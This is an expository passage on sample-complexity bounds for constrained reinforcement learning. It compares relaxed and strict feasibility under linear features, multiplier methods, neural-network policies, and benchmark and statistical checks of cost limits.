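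The algorithm first chooses a core set of about $d$ state-action pairs whose features represent all the others well. It samples only these pairs and uses least squares to predict values everywhere else. If the errors at the core set add up instead of cancelling, a prediction can be off by up to $\sqrt{2d}$ times the largest of them. Correcting for this takes about $d$ times as many samples per pair, and with about $d$ pairs the total grows like $d^2$. No algorithm can avoid the $d^2$, because the lower bound for linear problems is $\Omega(d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2)$ even without a cost limit.

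In each round of the multiplier loop, a solver finds a good policy for the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, and a separate procedure then estimates that policy's expected cost. An algorithm with a table of estimated transition probabilities doesn't need the separate procedure, because it can compute the reward and cost of any policy from the table. Without such a table, the solver estimates only the combined reward. With $\lambda=5$, overestimating the reward by 1 and the cost by 0.2 produces errors that cancel in the combined reward, but the multiplier update would use the wrong cost.

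For strict feasibility, Liu also proves a lower bound of

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{d^2H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right).$$

An earlier preprint of *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, the paper the thesis is based on, had only conjectured that the dependence on $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ was optimal. The hard problems have just four states, so the difficulty comes entirely from the features. But the theorem requires $\zeta$ to be below about 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ below 0.002, so it doesn't settle how much data a task with $\zeta=2$ needs.

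A factor of $H$ separates the upper bounds from the lower bounds under both standards. For problems without a limit, an existing method removes this factor by estimating how uncertain the next state's value is at each pair and building the core set accordingly. Xingtu Liu explains that this fails here because the values depend on the multiplier, so every round would need its own core set and samples. With $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=2$, the relaxed settings require about 360,000 rounds, and collecting new data in each one would increase the number of samples by far more than the factor of 10 that the method removes.

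Yu and colleagues use such weights for online learning, in a regression on transitions that the agent has already collected, and they attribute their near-optimal regret to the resulting tighter confidence intervals. Their model differs from the linear one described here in assuming that the transition probabilities are an unknown weighted sum of known models. For the linear model, the thesis converts a 2022 online regret bound into $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions for relaxed feasibility and $d^3H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility, each $d$ times the corresponding simulator bound.

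*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm with linear features for online learners that must meet the limit in every training episode. According to the paper, this problem is well understood for small state spaces, but there are few results for larger ones.

### Why the ratio is the same

In the table, "range" means the largest possible total cost, or the largest possible average cost in an endless run. The first row also gives the ratio for the episode counts of Liu, Li and Yang.

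| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Range | Strict divided by relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, separate states | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $H$ | $(H/\zeta)^2$ |
| $M$ limits | $M\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $M^3SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $H$ | $M^2(H/\zeta)^2$ |
| Average reward | $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA(B+W)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 1 | $(1/\zeta)^2$ |
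| Linear features | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $H$ | $(H/\zeta)^2$ |

With a single limit, requiring zero violation instead of allowing small violations multiplies the bound by $(\text{range}/\zeta)^2$, whether the task has a horizon, runs forever or uses features. If $\zeta$, the room the safest policy leaves under the limit, is a fifth of the range, this factor is 25. The published bound for $M$ limits is an exception because it has an extra factor of $M^2$, but running the relaxed algorithm with lower limits removes that factor.

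The pattern follows from a theorem in the thesis that applies to any solver. Suppose $f$ bounds both the error of the cost estimates and the solver's error, measured relative to the size of the combined reward. The relaxed version of the algorithm then loses at most $4f$ in reward and exceeds the limit by at most $6f$. The strict version tightens the limit by $4f$, never exceeds the original limit, and loses at most

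$$\frac{16fH}{\zeta}$$

in reward. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, relaxed feasibility needs $f=\varepsilon/6$ and strict feasibility needs $f=\varepsilon\zeta/(16H)$. The second is smaller by a factor of about $2.7H/\zeta$. Since the data grows like $1/f^2$, the ratio is $(H/\zeta)^2$ times a constant. With the constants of this theorem, the 25 becomes about 178.

The exponent 2 comes from the rate at which averages of independent samples become more accurate. For a method that learns more slowly, requiring zero violation multiplies the number of episodes by a larger factor. The method of Tran and colleagues needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes for its guarantee on the last policy. If a designer made that guarantee strict by lowering the limit and the tolerance in the same way, the factor would be $(H/\zeta)^6$, which is 15,625 in the example instead of 25.

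For linear features, the ratio is between two upper bounds that may both be too high. Dividing the strict lower bound by the relaxed upper bound gives $H/\zeta^2$, and dividing the strict upper bound by the relaxed lower bound gives $H^3/\zeta^2$. The true worst-case ratio lies between these two values, up to logarithmic factors. At $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.02$, the range is 25,000 to 2.5 million.

### Neural-network policies

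Robots that learn from camera images and language models that learn from human feedback use neural networks, which learn their own features. None of the bounds above covers neural networks, but parts of the algorithms can still be used. The multiplier update needs only an estimate of the current policy's cost, which the agent gets by running a batch of episodes. To tighten the limit, the designer only has to enter a smaller number.

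The proofs assume that each round finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier, but training a neural network for a few gradient steps from its previous parameters may leave it far from the best policy. By the theorem on general solvers, with $H=10$ and $\zeta=2$, a persistent error of $f=0.1$ allows a reward loss of 8 out of a possible 10 under strict feasibility. Above $f=\zeta/6\approx0.33$, the strict guarantee no longer applies. More data reduces the part of $f$ that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from imperfect optimisation or from a network that can't represent the right policy.

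The confidence bounds fail too. In a small problem, the learner counts its visits to each state and uses the counts to bound the error in its estimates. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it has no useful counts. The designer can still tighten the limit but, without a formula for the margin, usually has to find it by trial and error.

The mixture policy is also rarely practical, because it requires storing thousands of large networks and drawing one for each episode. Developers usually deploy the last network instead, which the guarantee on the average policy doesn't cover.

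Some theory covers general parameterized policies, which can include neural networks. In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps of an endless run. The proof assumes that the policy's gradients are smooth and bounded, and that the learner knows the mixing time, which measures how quickly the process stops depending on its starting state. This rate corresponds to the familiar $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps for an error of $\varepsilon$. But the violation only shrinks towards zero, so the result is closer to relaxed than to strict feasibility.

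Two older methods show how practitioners adapted the ideas. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep each new policy close to the last one and use a local approximation to predict whether it will meet the limit. If the approximation is computed exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

$$b+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\kappa$ limits the size of the update. The quantity $\alpha$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With $\kappa=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the second term is 140. No policy can have a total cost above 100 at this discount factor, so the guarantee is empty at these settings.

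*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses the oscillation of the multiplier. Under the standard update, the multiplier is at its highest when the cost returns to the limit, so it pushes the cost too far below it. The paper's method adds one term for the current violation, which disappears as soon as the cost meets the limit, and another that responds when the cost is rising. Together with the standard update, these are the three terms engineers use in thermostats and cruise control.

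Methods with stronger theoretical guarantees don't always perform better in practice. When Ray and colleagues compared methods on the Safety Gym tasks, simple multiplier methods generally kept the average cost close to the limit of 25. Constrained policy optimisation often exceeded the limit despite its guarantee for each update, and they suspected that approximation errors were the cause. The multiplier methods also earned much less reward than agents trained without a limit. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the unconstrained agents earned part of their reward through unsafe behaviour.

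Benchmark results of this kind are averages, usually over a few training runs, and can hide violations in individual runs. Five policies with costs of 10, 15, 20, 35 and 40 have an average cost of 24, which is within a limit of 25, but two of them are well over the limit.

Each policy's measured cost is also uncertain. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3. A measured cost of 23 is compatible with a true cost of 27, and the designer would need a measurement of about 20 or less to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. This calculation uses a normal approximation, which can fail when rare episodes are very costly. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and works for any policy, including a neural network, but with 1,000-step episodes and a margin of 2.5, it requires about 240,000 test episodes.
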